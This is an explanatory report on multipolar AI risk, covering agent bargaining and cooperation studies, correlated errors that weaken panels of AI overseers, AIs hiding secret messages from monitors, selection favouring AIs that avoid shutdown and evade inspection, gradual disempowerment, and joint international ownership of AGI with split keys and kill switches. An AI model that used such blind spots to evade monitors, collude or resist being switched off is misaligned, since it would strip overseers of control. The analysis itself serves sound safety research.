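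Private information can prevent AI agents from making deals that would benefit both sides, however intelligent they are. Suppose an agent is selling a machine worth £50 to its owner. The buyer is equally likely to be willing to pay up to £100 or up to £60, and the seller can't tell which. Asking £100 brings a £50 profit half the time, or £25 on average, while asking £60 guarantees a £10 profit. The agent therefore asks £100, and half the time there is no sale, even though a price of £55 would have suited both sides. A more intelligent agent would make the same choice, so it would help more if the buyer could prove what the machine was worth to it.

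Whether better alignment would help depends on whose interests the agents serve. The fishing agents were perfectly aligned with their owners, but agents that also weighed the other company's interests might have saved the lake. Some evidence suggests that training can produce cooperative agents. Vallinder and Hughes had groups of models play a repeated cooperation game over several generations, with later agents inheriting successful strategies. Claude agents kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. GPT-4 agents started at about 70% and declined, and Gemini agents often fell below 60%.

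This counts against the view of Pierucci and colleagues that, under certain conditions, agents inevitably drift into harmful behaviour that benefits them, whatever their safety training. But cooperation can leave an agent's owner worse off. An agent that always fishes lightly earns only 3 against a ruthless rival, so its owner has a reason to replace it with a more ruthless one unless a common rule restrains the rival too.

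More capable agents may also be better at hiding collusion. Motwani and colleagues tested whether models could slip secret messages past an equally capable overseer. GPT-2 never succeeded, while GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time and GPT-4 26%.

Advanced agents might eventually be able to make promises they can't break, for example by letting others inspect their code. Hammond and colleagues note that this could make agents trust one another more, although the approach had no practical applications in early 2025. Such promises would help the two fishing companies save their lake, but the two petrol stations could also use them to keep their prices high.

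## Do many AIs keep one another in check, and for how long?

In a world with many AIs, a misaligned one might do only limited harm. If a bank's AI started moving customers' savings into an account it controlled, AIs at other banks could refuse the transfers, an investigator's AI could trace the money, and the developer could work out what had gone wrong before training the next version. Developers could learn from each failure among thousands of AIs, whereas they would have only one try at aligning a single AI in charge.

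For many AIs to keep one another in check, the others must notice when one goes rogue, which they may not do if they have the same blind spots. They must be able to stop the rogue AI before it does irreversible damage. They must also stay well behaved through years of competition with one another.

### Five overseers with one blind spot

Suppose five AIs check every action of a sixth, and any of them can halt it. Each misses 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, all five will miss the same dangerous action once in 100,000 times (0.1⁵).

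Safety engineers have long known that backup systems rarely fail independently. Two pressure sensors may share one fitting on a pipe, and if dirt clogs it, neither will detect high pressure. This is a common-cause failure, in which supposedly separate safeguards fail for one shared reason. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish the root cause (here, the dirt) from the coupling factor that exposes several parts to it (the shared fitting). Other coupling factors include shared software, maintenance staff and location.

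The beta-factor model is the simplest way to include shared causes in the calculation. A handbook from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, gives the formula as Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ. Q is the chance that one component fails, and β is the fraction of its failures that have a shared cause. The model assumes that a shared cause makes every component fail at once. For the five overseers, with Q at 10% and β at 30%, the working is:

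- A shared cause makes all five miss: 0.3 × 10% = 3%.
- A given overseer misses for a reason of its own: 0.7 × 10% = 7%.
- All five miss for separate reasons: 0.07⁵ = 0.0000017, or about 1 in 600,000.
- All five miss, for whatever reason: about 3%.

That is 3,000 times as often as if they were independent.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Two overseers all miss | Five overseers all miss | Ten overseers all miss |
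|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.001% | 0.00000001% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

With β at 30%, going from five overseers to ten makes almost no difference. Making each overseer twice as accurate or removing half of the shared causes would halve the figure from 3% to 1.5%.

A β of 30% would be very high for hardware. Rausand and Lundteigen report that a standard checklist gives β values between 0.5% and 10%, and 30% is the worst possible score on an older one. The all-or-nothing assumption is also pessimistic. With β at 30%, the misses of any two overseers have a correlation of about 0.28, where 0 means independence and 1 means that they always miss the same actions. If dangerous actions instead vary gradually in how hard they are to spot (a beta-binomial model), the same correlation implies that all five overseers miss about 0.6%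 of them, which is still more than 600 times the rate for independent overseers.

### How similar are language models' mistakes?

Language models' mistakes seem to be at least this correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. The questions may explain part of this, since some wrong answers would tempt anybody. But models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers allowed for shared companies and designs.

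The same researchers simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked the applicants independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Models then marked other models' answers without an answer key. A Qwen model from Alibaba judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta right 67% of the time. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A model that oversees others may therefore be most lenient towards those that make mistakes similar to its own.

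A panel of AI overseers provides less of a check than its size suggests if its members tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families (groups of related models, usually from one company) on whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent votes, so these nine were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

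Some of the "errors" are debatable, because people often disagree about such questions and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. But the result was similar on other tests, including one in which the judges chose the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, found that 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, although the panel still did better than any of its members.

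Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All the models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs. With so few shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and mistakes in the answer key might account for a few of them. But Chen found a similar excess in programming, where all the models failed on the same 7.9% of tasks.

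An obvious remedy is to choose overseers from different model families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with pairs of models that judged whether statements were true. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Their measurements and the other 2026 results suggest that mixing families lowers the correlation between models' errors, but often not by much.

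| Study and task | Correlation within a family | Correlation between families |
|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Chen, a mixture of mostly easier questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true-or-false statements | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Even the drop from 0.36 to 0.26 hardly helped. Both members of a pair accepted 9.8% of the false statements when they came from the same family, and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another method of reading the internal activity, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

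Overseers' accuracy matters more than a low correlation between their mistakes. If two overseers each miss a fraction *p* of dangerous actions, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, both miss a fraction *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 20% and ρ is 0.36, that is 9.8%. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%, while halving *p* instead reduces it to 4.2%. More accurate models tend to be more alike, but even if the correlation rose to 0.6, the more accurate pair would both miss only 6.4%.

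These experiments measure honest mistakes. A rogue AI would look for actions that its overseers tend to miss, so the overseers might do much worse against it than on a random set of questions. Some overseers might even collude with it. But an overseer that can read a bank's records has more evidence than a model answering an exam question from memory.

Developers can find some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking each overseer about two statements that can't both be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two overseers accept both statements, they must have made the same mistake. But if both accept only the false statement, developers who don't know the answer can't tell them apart from two overseers that are right.

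A safeguard that doesn't use a language model is more likely to be independent. For example, a bank could cap the amount its AI can transfer in an hour, and the cap would hold even if every overseer approved a larger transfer.

One advantage of shared faults is that a developer who finds one can fix it in every copy. But developers can't learn from failures that every overseer misses, and those are the failures they most need to learn from.

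### When can the majority contain a rogue AI?

If the other AIs do notice a rogue AI that has 5% of the world's computing power, they could use their 95% to stop it even if defence took 19 times as much computing power as attack. But they also have other work to do. If they used only 2% of their computing power for defence, that would be 1.9% of the world's total against the rogue's 5%. They could then win only if defence took less than about 38% as much computing power as attack.

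Having well-behaved AIs outnumber dangerous ones helps much less if a single successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose 1,000 AIs each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of trying to cause a catastrophe and succeeding. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 9.5% a year. With 10,000 AIs, it rises to 63%. Adding well-behaved AIs makes the world safer only if they reduce the risk from other AIs by more than the risk that they become attackers themselves.

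A well-behaved majority can contain many cyberattacks. Defenders can search their own software for flaws before an attacker does, disconnect infected machines and restore lost data from backups. One fix can protect millions of computers. But an attacker needs only one flaw, and a fix doesn't protect machines whose owners haven't installed it.

Shared software can also turn a cyberattack into a common-cause failure. The shipping company Maersk had about 150 servers that controlled access to its network, and each served as a backup for the others. In 2017, malware called NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which was independent of the others only because a power cut had taken it offline. Maersk used that server to rebuild its network.

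A biological weapon is much harder to contain once someone has released it. An outbreak that began with 100 people and doubled every three days would infect about 100 million within 60 days if nothing slowed it. Well-behaved AIs might design a vaccine in hours, but the later steps would take longer. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. Even without long trials, factories would have to make billions of doses, and people's immune systems would take weeks to respond.

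The majority has a better chance of protecting people if it acts before a virus is released. An AI needs DNA, laboratory equipment and a person or robot to make one, so suppliers could screen orders and refuse suspicious ones. Governments could also stockpile masks and install air filters that work against almost any airborne disease. Defenders need to control the physical steps of a biological attack in advance, whereas they can rely partly on repairing the damage after a cyberattack.

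A balance of power among AIs protects people only if at least some of the powerful AIs aim to protect them and are able to. AIs don't catch diseases, so rival AIs could keep one another in check even after a pandemic had killed their owners.

### Natural selection among AIs

Competition could also change what most AIs are like. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that evolution will shape AIs, because it needs only three conditions, none of them biological: members of a population must differ, new members must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AIs already have different designs and instructions, developers base new models on old ones, and companies copy whatever sells.

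Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish AIs, meaning those whose behaviour spreads their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's AI has more options, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it. AIs that persuade people not to switch them off will also last longer than those that don't.

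Even a small advantage can let ruthless AIs spread through a population. Suppose they start as 1% of all AIs and spread 5% faster than the rest in each generation. They would make up half of the population after about 94 generations. That would take more than 23 years if a generation is a major new model every three months, but less than two if AIs update themselves every week. Hendrycks also argues that the speed of change depends on the length of a generation, and expects AIs to pass through generations far faster than people do.

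Hendrycks also notes that variety makes a population more resilient, just as planting several kinds of seed protects a farmer from a disease that attacks one of them. This creates a dilemma for anyone who relies on AIs to check one another, because varied AIs are less likely to share a blind spot but also give selection more differences to act on.

The three conditions also apply to washing machines, which vary, resemble earlier models and sell at different rates. Selection has mostly made them better at washing clothes, because buyers decide which ones spread. So the conditions alone don't show that AIs will become selfish. Hendrycks's case depends on how AIs differ from ordinary products. An AI can win customers by seeming useful when it isn't, and it may eventually design its own successors. The argument is strongest if people stop choosing which AIs spread, or can no longer tell what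 they are choosing.

### Competition that no company can stop

A similar danger could arise even if no AI tried to spread itself. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagines software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. It works so well that managers let it run their staff directly. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, because they can agree deals faster that way, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it.

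At first, people enjoy cheap goods and generous retirement packages. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with looser ones. By the time people realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland.

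Critch tells the story several times with different details, such as companies automating their engineers before their managers, or banks automating instead of being replaced, but the ending is the same. Critch compares this with a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If you distract one, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Stopping one reckless company would likewise achieve little if another took its place, so Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as aligning the AIs.

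One objection is that a company with a well-aligned AI could automate just as thoroughly, trade just as fast and then spend the profits on whatever its owners wanted. Competition would force the company to be efficient without forcing it to work against its owners. The production web would then be dangerous only if the AIs' goals were wrong.

This objection is convincing about harm to a company's own shareholders, but less so about harm to everyone else. A perfectly aligned company might still drain a river if its owners gained more from the water than they lost from the damage. People who owned no shares would have no say in how the companies used their profits. Critch's story therefore depends either on failures of alignment or on failures of law and ownership, which have different remedies.

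### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on what happens to institutions when people stop being useful to them. People influence governments and companies by voting and by choosing what to buy. According to the paper, they also have a less visible influence because these institutions can't function without human work.

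A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and skilled workers has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the need for an educated population helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. If AIs did the work and most tax revenue came from AI companies' profits, governments would have less reason to listen to voters, even if no AI seized power or disobeyed anyone.

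This could happen during a boom. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century. Suppose AI made the economy ten times as large but cut the workers' share to 5%. Total wages would fall by a sixth. People might still live well on investments or government payments, but they would have much less economic influence. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford what they need to survive.

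The same argument applies to culture. Ideologies that ruin their believers' lives have usually been limited because they need living believers to spread them. AIs could go on spreading such an ideology however many people it harmed.

These changes could also reinforce one another. Voters might try to protect jobs by law, but companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could spend some of the profits on lobbying and persuasion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI with its developer's intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent this process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

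Oil-rich countries offer a rough test. Many governments funded by oil instead of taxes on workers are autocratic, which fits this argument. But Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can outlast a government's need for its citizens' work, at least for several decades. However, Norway still needs its people to run hospitals, staff its army and extract the oil.

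The timing also depends on how far automation goes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still did a third of all useful work, governments and companies would continue to need them.

### What could slow the erosion?

Law can make ruthlessness unprofitable. If breaking a rule brings in £1 million and companies have a 1 in 10 chance of getting caught, a fine of more than £10 million makes obeying the rule the better strategy. Selection then favours law-abiding AIs. Critch replies that regulators may fall behind, and that competition law often looks for harm to consumers, which is hard to prove when prices are falling. Kulveit and colleagues would add that the companies may help write the law. So legal protections are likely to work best if governments adopt them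 while people still have economic power.

Trade could also protect people, because AIs can benefit from trading with people even if the AIs are better at everything. Suppose an AI can produce 100 reports or 20 meals in an hour, and a person can produce one report or one meal. The AI gives up five reports for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the person cooks a meal and trades it to the AI's owner for three reports, both sides gain.

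But this doesn't guarantee a living wage. Companies can copy an AI far more easily than they can train more people. If 10p of computing power can do an hour of someone's work, no employer has a reason to pay that person much more than 10p an hour. People who own shares or land would still have something valuable to sell, but only while the law protects their property.

If one AI or company tries to dominate the world, the others have good reason to unite against it. A leader with 30% of the world's computing power is stronger than any one of seven rivals with 10% each, but together the rivals have more than twice as much. But they can't wait too long. If the leader's computing power doubles every year and theirs doubles every two years, it will overtake all seven combined in about two and a half years. Coalitions are also hard to hold together. Revolutionary and Napoleonic France defeated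 five of them before the sixth captured Paris in 1814.

Coalitions offer little protection against slower dangers. Critch's production web has no leader to unite against, and the members of a coalition may all be replacing their workers with AI. A coalition of AIs could even stop any one AI from dominating and still leave people with no influence over the result.

The most direct answer to Hendrycks's argument is for people to control selection. As long as they decide which AIs to copy and which to shut down, they can breed AIs for good behaviour, much as farmers bred docile cattle. In the example where ruthless AIs spread 5% faster than the rest, inspectors would only have to catch and remove about 5% of the ruthless ones in each generation to stop their share from growing.

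That seems achievable, but the inspectors would mostly catch the AIs that were bad at hiding. The surviving AIs would be better at hiding, and so would the AIs that developers based on them. If the inspectors were themselves language models with similar blind spots, they might keep reporting that nearly every AI was well behaved while the ruthless ones multiplied. People would keep control only if their inspections improved at least as fast as the AIs' ability to pass them.

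## Could several countries own one advanced AI together?

In one kind of federated design, several countries own a single AI project and decide together what it builds. No single government would control the AI, and nobody would have to rely on rival AIs to check each other. The hard part is ensuring that each member keeps real influence over decisions once the AI is powerful enough for one of them to want sole control.

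### How Intelsat shared power

Countries have jointly owned an important technology before. The research organisation Forethought describes one case in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built the first global network of communications satellites.

The United States could have built the network alone, but it chose to share mainly for political reasons. It wanted a quick victory in the space race and more influence in developing countries, and it didn't want the telephone company AT&T to build a private monopoly that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other nations. Two years later the US, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Members put in capital and paid for what they used,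 and in exchange they got satellite service, a share of the returns and free access to the inventions. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. The first satellite launched in 1965, and the network reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

Votes depended on how much each country was expected to use the system. The US began with 60.1% and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed 12.5% from other members, just under a third of their votes. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, enough to approve a launch with the US, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

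The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the US promised to renegotiate them later, when everyone expected its technical lead to be smaller. The new agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, took management away from COMSAT and made it easier for members to set up regional systems. By the 1990s Intelsat faced competition from those systems and from fibre-optic cables, and the US had lost much of its motive for supporting it when the Cold War ended. Its members privatised it in 2001.

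### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The promise to renegotiate was believable because the American lead was likely to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that the US may be less willing to make the same trade if its dominance in AI is likely to grow. If AGI speeds up AI research, the country that controls it could be far stronger when the talks reopen than when it signed.

A global satellite network also needs ground stations in other countries, so the US needed its partners' consent for as long as the system ran. But an AGI could run entirely in American data centres. America's allies have some bargaining power they lacked in 1964, because the US depends on ASML in the Netherlands for chipmaking machines and on TSMC in Taiwan for chips. This power would fade once the US had enough chips or could make its own, so the allies would get the best terms by negotiating early.

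Military and civilian uses would also be harder to separate with AGI than with satellites. Intelsat carried telephone calls and television, while armed forces built their own satellites for secret messages. The same AGI model might both design medicines and plan cyberattacks. Governments also have less control over AI than they had over satellites. In the 1960s, the American government had developed much of the satellite technology and controlled the rockets, whereas private companies now lead AI development and own almost all the chips.

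Agreement could be easier to reach on AI than on satellite communications because more money is at stake. Forethought puts the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at over $600 billion, and AGI could be worth far more. A country might accept a small share of something that valuable on terms it would otherwise refuse.

### MacAskill's plan

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how an "Intelsat for AGI" might work. He includes a draft treaty, and accepts that this much detail makes the plan "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". He defines AGI more strictly than usual, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts can.

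The project would have nine founding members. Five are the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. A bigger lead would let the project slow down at dangerous moments without a rival catching up.

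Members would need the project's approval to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ operations, about 2,000 times the estimated amount used to train Covenant-72B. Countries outside the project that kept to the same limit would be "in good standing" and would receive cheap access to the project's models, part of the profits and a promise that the project wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would be shut out of AI-related trade.

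Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes an international project that deliberately leaves most power with the US. It argues that other countries can secure most of the benefits of such a project by having real influence over only a few decisions. The US would gain money, foreign talent and first claim on scarce chips. If it still preferred to go alone, its allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or to supply China instead.

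MacAskill tentatively favours such a project over a purely American one, regulated private companies or a project run by the United Nations. (Whether the West should combine its efforts at all is a separate question about who would gain power.) But in a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant about the project. He now thinks it more likely that software improvements alone will produce only a muted acceleration, and that commercial incentives will solve alignment. Forethought doesn't currently plan to continue this research.

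### Who can win a vote?

MacAskill divides the project's equity, and the votes that go with it, as follows.

| Holder | Share of equity | Can it vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Non-founding members that buy shares | 23% | Countries can, companies can't |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US can make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

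If countries buy the whole 23% and the 10% also carries votes, the founders together have 67% of the votes. This is just over two-thirds, so they can outvote the rest of the world if they all agree. If one founder with an average share (1.9%) changes sides, the others need votes from outside the group.

If companies buy the 23% instead, their shares carry no votes. That leaves 77 voting points, of which the US holds 52, or 67.5%. The US then passes the two-thirds test by itself, and the only remaining check on it is the need for five other founders.

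| Who buys the 23% | Does the 10% carry votes? | US share of votes | All nine founders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| Countries | No | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| Companies | Yes | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Companies | No | 77.6% | 100% |

The 67.5% figure assumes that the two-thirds threshold applies to the votes that members can cast. If it applied to all equity, the US's 52% would never be enough. The figure also assumes that companies buy almost all the shares on sale. If countries bought more than one of the 23 percentage points, the US would fall below two-thirds. However, the project would sell these shares in stages. If unsold shares carried no votes, the US would also have 67.5% at the start, before anyone had bought any.

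The draft treaty doesn't settle the question of the 10%. It lists influence over decisions as a benefit that members receive on top of what countries in good standing get, which suggests that non-members wouldn't vote. If so, countries would have to buy more than 11 of the 23 points to bring the US below two-thirds of the vote.

More seriously, the treaty's voting clause leaves out the founders' rule and requires only two-thirds of the vote share for a major decision. This is probably a drafting slip, since the rule appears twice in the main proposal. But as written, if companies bought the shares, the clause would let the US choose the developer, release the weights, decide which countries were in good standing and amend the treaty without the support of a single ally.

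The list of major decisions matters almost as much. The draft names nine, including when to deploy a model and what limits to put on its values, but starting a training run isn't one of them. It's also unclear whether "deploy" covers using a model inside the project to do AI research, which is where a runaway lead would begin. The US might be able to decide both by simple majority. By contrast, the board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for a national project would vote on both.

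Even with the founders' rule, the Five Eyes countries have five of the six founders they need. The four chip-supplying countries can stop them only if all four stay together, so the US would need to win over just one, perhaps by offering it more of the project's work.

### Nine countries, one key

The plan's second safeguard doesn't depend on votes. The project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could read them unless six of the nine agreed. MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method in cryptography. The simplest way to use it is to encrypt the weights with a key, which is a very large number, and split the key among the founders.

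In a simple version, any two participants can recover the key together. Suppose the key is 7. The person setting up the system picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each participant a different point on it, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two participants can find the key by drawing the line through their points and seeing where it crosses the axis. One participant alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere.

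For six of nine, the project needs a curve that takes six points to pin down:

*y* = *k* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Here *k* is the key and the five *a*'s are random numbers. Each founder receives one point. Six founders have six equations for six unknowns, so they can solve for *k*. With five points, every possible key still fits equally well. (Real systems use the remainders after division by a large prime number, so that the size of a founder's number gives nothing away.)

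This method gives each founder one of the nine shares of the key, although their votes are unequal. Any six founders can recover the model, and 28 of the 84 possible groups of six don't include the US, which has 52% of the equity. The founders could lose three shares to a fire or a careless official and still recover the model, but losing a fourth would make it permanently unreadable.

Secret sharing protects a model much better in storage than in use. With today's practical methods, a computer has to decrypt the weights to run them. Once six founders had unlocked a model for everyday work, usable copies would exist in every data centre that ran it. Protected chips could make those copies harder to extract, but a government that controlled the building and the machines might still extract them, given plenty of time.

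### What if the host seizes the machines?

Half of the project's computing power would be in the US. MacAskill worries that the US government might create AGI with its partners' help and then take full control of the data centres. He proposes fitting them with kill switches that the leaders of all nine founding countries can use.

He doesn't specify how many leaders would have to agree to a shutdown. If any one of them could shut everything down, a single mistake or hacked account would be enough to cause it. If each founder had a 2% chance of that each year, the project would have about a 17% chance of an unwanted shutdown each year. If six had to agree, the US could prevent a shutdown by persuading three others to refuse. A low threshold makes sense early on, when a pause would do little harm, but it would be much more dangerous once hospitals and power grids relied on the AI.

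A government planning a seizure would also try to disconnect the switches first. The project could make this harder by designing the machines to stop unless they regularly received new permission from the founders, so that cutting the connection would shut them down. But that wouldn't help if the government had already copied the weights to other machines.

MacAskill thinks the US might not accept foreign kill switches. His fallback, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, is for each founding country to own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own. The US would find this easier to accept because it would be a weaker check. If the other countries destroyed half of the chips, the US would still have the other half and perhaps the world's only AGI. Neither the kill switches nor the split weights are in the draft treaty, so negotiators would have to add them.

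### Deadlock

Any four of the nine founders can block a major decision. The US can also block one alone, because everyone else together never has more than 48% of the votes. If each founder independently has an 80% chance of supporting a proposal, there is about a 75% chance that the US and at least five other founders agree, ignoring the vote-share requirement. If all nine had to agree, the chance would be only 13%.

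The danger of deadlock depends on what happens while it lasts. If members can't agree to release a model, it stays unreleased, which is usually safer. But if a member secretly trains its own model and the others can't agree on a punishment, the cheating continues. The draft treaty classes both as major decisions and sets the same voting threshold for them. It might work better to require broad agreement to release a model and much less to stop one.

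Intelsat's rule of lowering the voting threshold after 60 days was a sensible way out of deadlock, and MacAskill's plan has no equivalent. But 60 days is a long time in AI. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by almost half in that time.

### Leaks

A joint project has more money for security but more places where secrets could leak. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, developers may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights. Nine governments could provide plenty of help. But if each had an independent 5% chance per year of letting a usable copy of the weights escape, the chance of at least one leak would be about 37% a year.

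Splitting the key would stop many such leaks, since a spy who stole five shares still couldn't reconstruct it. However, data centres in several countries need working copies of the model. Spreading the machines out protects the other founders from an American seizure, but it gives thieves more sites to break into. The project could reduce the risk by running its most dangerous models at only one or two sites, though this would give those hosts more power.

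No key can stop researchers from taking better training methods home with them, either.

### Would China join?

MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he assumes the US would refuse to include it, but he would invite it to join as an ordinary member. He also leaves out Taiwan to make Chinese membership more likely, even though Taiwan makes the chips the project most needs. Taiwan could still join as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the World Trade Organization.

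The terms aren't very attractive for China. It would have to submit its largest training runs to the project for approval. In return it could buy shares and vote, but it would have no part of the key and no access to the kill switches. Even if it bought all 23 points on sale and every country in good standing voted with it, together they would have only 33% of the vote. That is just too little to block the nine founders, so China would have real influence only when the founders disagreed.

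If China stayed out, the project would still be racing against it, though perhaps with a comfortable lead. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the US controls about 75% of the world's computing power for AI, China 15% and the EU 5%. A five-to-one advantage might allow the project to pause for several months. That advantage would matter much less if China stole the model's weights, and being shut out of AI-related trade would give China a stronger reason to try.

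### Selling shares to the world

Bostrom proposes a less formal kind of joint ownership called open global investment. One or more AI companies would sell shares to people and governments worldwide, including in rival countries. The host government, probably the US, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom argues that property law is more reliable than a newly created organisation, and that wealthy shareholders everywhere would have a reason to defend their property rights.

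The main attraction is speed, because AI companies already work roughly like this and nobody would have to negotiate a new organisation before AGI arrived. Chinese investors could take part from the beginning, which might slightly reduce China's urge to race, although Bostrom doesn't expect China to give up its own projects.

But owning shares doesn't guarantee control. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, a company issues three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and may reserve the stronger classes for citizens of countries that accept certain rules. If such a company had a million ordinary shares and 1,001 of the strongest, the holders of about 0.1% of the shares would have a majority of the votes, so investors from other countries could own nearly all of the company and still be outvoted on every decision.

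Bostrom also argues that his model would spread wealth more fairly than a national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. An American project that benefited all Americans equally and nobody else would score about 0.96, while he guesses that worldwide share ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92. Both scores are extremely unequal, and this comparison leaves out projects owned by several countries. A farmer with no savings would get no shares under Bostrom's model, except perhaps through a government or charity. MacAskill's plan reserves 10% of the equity for countries in good standing without requiring them to buy it, and allocates half of that in proportion to population.

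Neither design fully protects against a host government that decides to take the AI. A government willing to break a treaty for superintelligence would probably break a promise to shareholders too. Bostrom suggests extra protections similar to MacAskill's, namely data centres in several countries and perhaps a mechanism that lets a set number of parties disable the hardware remotely. A company could install these without waiting for a treaty, but its host government could forbid them.

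### What have governments agreed to?

By early December 2026, governments had signed several agreements about advanced AI, but most concerned rules or cooperation rather than a jointly owned system.

- In July, 29 countries agreed to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation. China backs it as a body for cooperation and global governance, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).
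- In September, 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports.
- On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration on evaluating models, accountability and reporting incidents. The text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to keep a way of shutting down models under their own control. It gives no government a switch. Neither the US nor China signed.
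- Also in November, the US and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*.

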